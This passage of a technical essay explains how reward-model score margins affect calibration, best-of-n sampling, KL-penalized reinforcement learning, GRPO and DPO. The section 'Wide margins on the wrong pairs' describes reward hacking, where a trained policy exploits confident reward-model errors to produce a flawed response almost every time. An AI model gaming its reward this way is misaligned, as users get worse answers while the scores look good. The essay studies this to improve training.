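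Platt scaling uses two numbers, a slope a and a constant b:

probability = σ(a · Δ + b).

The constant b should be 0 if Δ is the score of the first response minus the score of the second, because swapping the responses should turn a probability of 70 percent into 30 percent. With b = 0.5, two identical responses would each have a 62 percent chance of winning when listed first. A nonzero constant makes more sense when Δ is the lead of the higher-scored response and the formula predicts whether that response is really better.

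*WildReward* fitted Platt scaling on half of its test pairs to reach its calibration error of 2.76 percent. ArmoRM's error was 8.81 percent. The WildReward models learned from four levels of user satisfaction, without the pairwise ranking loss. A score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each of the first three levels, so all scores lie between 1 and 4.

On this narrow scale, the plain sigmoid would greatly underestimate how often the model is right. The model correctly ordered 87 percent of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, but the sigmoid of 0.2 is 55 percent. The fit therefore has to widen these margins, whereas it would have to narrow those of an overconfident model.

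A low calibration error after such a fit is weak evidence by itself, because a slope of zero would also bring the error close to zero. Both halves of the data came from one benchmark, so the result does not show that the same a and b would work on other prompts.

One temperature cannot correct errors that differ between kinds of pairs. Suppose a model gives every pair a margin of 2, but 98 percent of people agree on the maths pairs and only 60 percent on the style pairs. If there are equally many of each, the best T is 1.5 and the model predicts 79 percent for every pair. Its calibration error is then zero, even though its prediction is off by 19 points on every pair. Separate temperatures of 0.5 for maths and 4.9 for style would fix this, provided the developer can tell the two kinds apart. The same problem can recur within the style pairs if people are more divided on some of them than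 on others.

A single T also fails if small and large margins are distorted by different factors. For example, after training with a constant target margin of 3, a 55 percent preference has a margin of 1.55 and needs a T of 7.7, while a 73 percent preference needs a T of 3.6 and a 90 percent preference needs a T of 2.3. A flexible increasing curve could correct all three margins without changing the order, but fitting it would require more labels than fitting T. No increasing curve can correct a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, and a larger T only makes the model less confident in that ranking.

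## Does the size of the margins matter once the reward model is used?

Whether the size of the margins matters depends on how the reward model is used. Picking the best of several responses requires only the right order. In reinforcement learning, the size of the margins can matter a great deal unless the algorithm rescales them. A margin is a useful sign of confidence only if wider margins go with fewer errors.

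### Picking the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Changing the scores doesn't affect the choice if their order stays the same. Both Skywork models would pick the right answer to the apple problem, despite their very different margins.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give a formula that makes this explicit. Let u be the share of the language model's responses that score below a given response. If there are no ties and each individual response is rare, best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of that response by

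n · uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 4, a response that outscores 90 percent of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one that outscores half of them becomes half as likely. The formula depends on the scores only through the rank u.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no reward model can do better in best-of-n sampling than one that orders responses perfectly, because with a perfect order the best of the n candidates always gets the top score. If the order is imperfect and a bad response gets the top score, that response is selected whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10.

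### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which researchers then call the policy. Developers usually maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − β · KL(policy, starting model).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

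For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting probability of response y and r(y) its score. The policy that maximizes the objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include the short proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

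β · log Z − β · KL(policy, π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

For two responses A and B with a score margin of Δ between them, the formula gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp(Δ/β).

Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the optimal policy here either, but multiplying them does. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces A if the starting model produces A and B equally often.

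| Score margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 3 | 95.3% | practically 100% |

At β = 1 these shares equal the win probabilities, so the policy produces A as often as the reward model predicts people will prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are raised to the tenth power. A preference of 73 to 27 for A then makes the policy produce A almost every time, even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated.

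A developer can compensate for the overall scale by choosing a different β. To give the apple answers the same ratio of probabilities with both Skywork models, β would have to be about 2.5 times as large for the smaller model. But one β can't correct scales that differ between prompts. Suppose the margin is 0.1 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the developer wants the better response 90 percent of the time on both. The first prompt needs a β of 0.046 and the second needs 0.46.

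Balashankar and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding the margins. They replace each response's score with its rank u, estimated by comparing it with 100 responses from the starting model. Every prompt then has the same spread of rewards. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, their policies won more comparisons for a given KL divergence than policies from several competing methods, and on Reddit summaries they did about equally well. This is fair evidence that reinforcement learning can work without the original margins. However, a win rate measures only how often a response is better, not by how much, so the test could not show whether larger margins would have led to larger improvements.

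The two uses of a reward model can also give the same result when the reward is based on ranks. If the reward is log u and β = 1/(n − 1), the factor exp(r/β) equals uⁿ⁻¹, so the optimal policy gives each response the same probability as best-of-n sampling does.

### Small margins can make learning slow

The formula for the optimal policy describes where training would end up, but not how long it takes to get there. Razin and colleagues relate the speed of training to the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy for a given prompt. It equals half the average squared score difference between two independently sampled responses, so it measures the typical size of the margins. If the policy produces only two responses, equally likely and with a margin of Δ, the variance is Δ²/4.

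A simple case shows why the variance affects speed. Suppose the policy writes A with probability q = σ(θ) and otherwise B, and training adjusts the single number θ. Ignoring the penalty, the slope of the average score is

q · (1 − q) · Δ.

At q = 0.5, the slope is 0.25 for a margin of 1 but only 0.0025 for a margin of 0.01. If training follows this slope, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a hundred times as long with the smaller margin, even though the reward model ranks A first in both cases.

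For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows with

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes the bound ten times larger. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores, and it does not depend on accuracy. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly. Like the growth formula for margins, the theorem assumes gradient flow. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few sampled responses.

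A second theorem compares two reward models, using a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response. The first model orders all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The second scores one good response far above the rest and orders nearly all the others wrongly. Training with the first model can increase the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with the second can increase it much faster, provided the policy is not too unlikely to produce the good response at the start.

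The variance of the rewards also depends on the language model being trained. If that model almost never produces the responses that the reward model separates well, their wide margins add little to the variance. The same reward model can therefore train one language model quickly and another slowly.

### What the experiments found

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy against several reward models, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five of the reward models on response pairs labeled by ArmoRM, and varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself from 0 to 100 percent. They made another reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the order of responses within every prompt but almost removes the margins on that half. They put all the reward models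 on a common overall scale before measuring the variance.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on them for half of the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on none of them | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, flattened on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses.

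Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so the negative correlation comes largely from the flattened reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. I would not take the correlation as a sign that accuracy does harm. The researchers add that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

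The link between variance and true reward was also weaker in three further experiments with a smaller Pythia model, where the correlations were 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Variance correlated much more strongly with the gain in the reward model's own scores, at 0.94, 0.66 and 0.89. So wide margins reliably help a policy raise its score, but whether its responses improve depends on whether the margins favor the better responses.

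*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* had found something similar a year earlier. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, and the best ones were trained with moderately accurate reward models. Score variance may explain part of this. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that produced the best language models gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward models did, but for factuality their scores were less variable.

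Multiplying all scores by a constant does not fix slow learning. It raises the variance of the scores but also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it did not change the trends in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues. They suggest training reward models for larger margins instead, which would help only if the extra margin went mostly to correctly ordered pairs.

### Wide margins on the wrong pairs

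Suppose a starting model writes a flawed response 1 percent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that response above all the others, which it scores equally. The table shows how often the flawed response appears once the reward model is used.

| Mistaken margin | Best of 4 | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 60% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 99.6% |

Best-of-4 sampling returns the flawed response whenever it is among the four candidates, so the size of the reward model's mistake makes no difference. In reinforcement learning, a small mistake does less damage than under best-of-4 sampling, but a large one makes the trained model give the flawed response almost every time. Ranking accuracy is the same in all three rows.

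This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy gets higher scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Real reward models can make such errors confidently, as those of Bai and colleagues did on the question about US presidential elections. Wide margins are also risky when people are evenly split on a pair, because the policy may then write only one kind of response even though half of the users prefer the other.

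Among the public reward models Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, with a RewardBench score of 65.4, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. In the Pythia experiments, long training against a learned reward model made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. Developers usually stop after a few epochs, well before reaching the optimal policy in the table. This limits the damage from wide margins that favor the wrong response, but it also makes a slow start more harmful.

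### Algorithms that divide by the spread

Some algorithms remove the scale of the scores before each update. They sample a group of responses to the same prompt and turn each score into an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the response. RLOO, the algorithm in the main experiments of Razin and colleagues, subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses

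advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The table shows the advantages for three groups of three responses.

| Scores | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 15, 0, −15 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 3, 1.1, 1 | 1.95, −0.9, −1.05 | 1.41, −0.65, −0.76 |

Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the RLOO advantages by ten and leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. The relative margins still matter under GRPO, as the last row shows, unless a group has only two responses. The advantages are then always 1 and −1, so a margin of 0.01 has the same effect as a margin of 10.

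GRPO removes the scale of the rewards when it divides by the standard deviation, not when it subtracts the group mean. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so it keeps the scale. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that this subtraction gives the RLOO advantages multiplied by a constant, which is 2/3 for groups of three.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale between prompts, which no single β can do. Apart from the effect of any small constant in the divisor, GRPO would have fully restored the margins that Razin and colleagues multiplied by 0.001. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle paths, shows that the division weights each group by one over its standard deviation. If the penalty stays outside the division, this is like multiplying β by the standard deviation, so prompts whose responses have nearly equal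 scores get the weakest penalty relative to those scores.

The division is worthwhile only if the small score differences reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus noise. When the true values in a group are nearly equal, the division enlarges the noise to the size of a real difference. In the paper's test with a Bradley-Terry style reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, leaving it out made little difference.

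*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case. It studies language models that recommend items, where the reward can be the share of people who named an item. Suppose one recommendation in a group of eight matches an item that 1 person in 40 named, and the other seven match nothing. The matching recommendation's advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. Another model trained well once the researchers also controlled its output length. They describe this amplification of small rewards as a worst case.

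The division discards useful information when a reward model's small margin correctly records that two responses are about equally good. It helps when the model ordered the responses correctly but gave them a small margin because it failed to separate their close hidden states. A group of scores doesn't show which case applies.

### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it still has score margins. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

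Δ = β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))].

DPO trains the policy by using this implied margin in the pairwise ranking loss. Widening the margin therefore means changing the probabilities the language model assigns to the two responses.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty ineffective when preferences are nearly certain. If everyone prefers A to B, the implied margin grows without limit, and π(B) goes to zero for any penalty strength β > 0. The same can happen when people disagree about a pair but the dataset has only one label for it.

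Suppose again that the starting model writes A and B equally often. The correct margin for an 80 percent preference for A is 1.39. With that margin, the optimal policy writes A 80 percent of the time at β = 1 and 53 percent at β = 10, because the stronger penalty keeps it closer to the starting model. With an infinite margin, it writes only A at both settings.

A separate reward model may protect against this because its training stops early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models are underfitted in practice, so their margins stay far below the infinite values that would minimize the loss. The policy then stays closer to the starting model. By this argument, some margins that look too small when judged by the training loss are useful. Developers can also stop DPO early, so the two methods differ in degree.

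The paper's alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss that pulls the implied margin towards one half. If everyone prefers A, the policy produces A with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3 percent at β = 0.1, 62 percent at β = 1 and 51 percent at β = 10. In a small test with three possible responses and one label for each pair, DPO ended up always choosing the response that had won both its comparisons, at every β tested. IPO stayed near the starting policy when β was large. The test trained three parameters for 18,000 steps, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how often the problem occurs in language models.

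### Reading the margin as confidence

A margin can also be used to decide how much effort to spend on a comparison. The judge in *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first names the better of two responses with a single token, A or B. The margin is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two tokens. If it is at least 5, the judge stops. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict, which may overturn the first.

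These margins come from token probabilities rather than two separate scores, but both kinds are log-odds, so the same rule would work with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Accuracy rose with the margin on all three training datasets examined. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the finished 14-billion-parameter judge.

| Procedure | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
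| First verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflection if the margin is below 5 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Reflection on every pair | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Reflecting only on doubtful pairs achieved about 70 percent of the average gain from reflecting on all pairs, while generating less text. The rest of the gain came from pairs on which the first verdict was confident. Any margin threshold that catches confident mistakes would also send many correct verdicts for review.

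How accurate the margins must be depends on the rule for choosing which pairs to review. If a developer sends the most doubtful fifth of all pairs to a slower judge, accuracy only has to rise with the margin. Doubling every margin would leave the selection unchanged. If the developer wants to review every pair with more than a 10 percent chance of error, the margins must give calibrated probabilities. The developer then reviews every pair with a margin below ln 9, or about 2.2. If the margins are three times too wide, the right threshold is 6.6, and a threshold of 2.2 would leave pairs with up to a 32 percent chance of error unreviewed.

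A fixed threshold such as 5 also depends on the scale of the margins staying the same. Training the *CAMEL* judge shifted its margins downwards, so the same threshold would have sent more pairs to reflection after training. A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3 percent, so even a verdict with 98 percent confidence would be sent to reflection. If the judge were calibrated, there would be little to gain from reconsidering such a verdict. That such a high threshold was useful therefore suggests that the raw margins were too wide.

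Even if margin is linked to accuracy on a benchmark, it may not be linked to human agreement. With the Bradley-Terry models that Zhang and colleagues tested, sorting pairs by margin would have given a developer almost no help in finding controversial ones to send to a panel of people.
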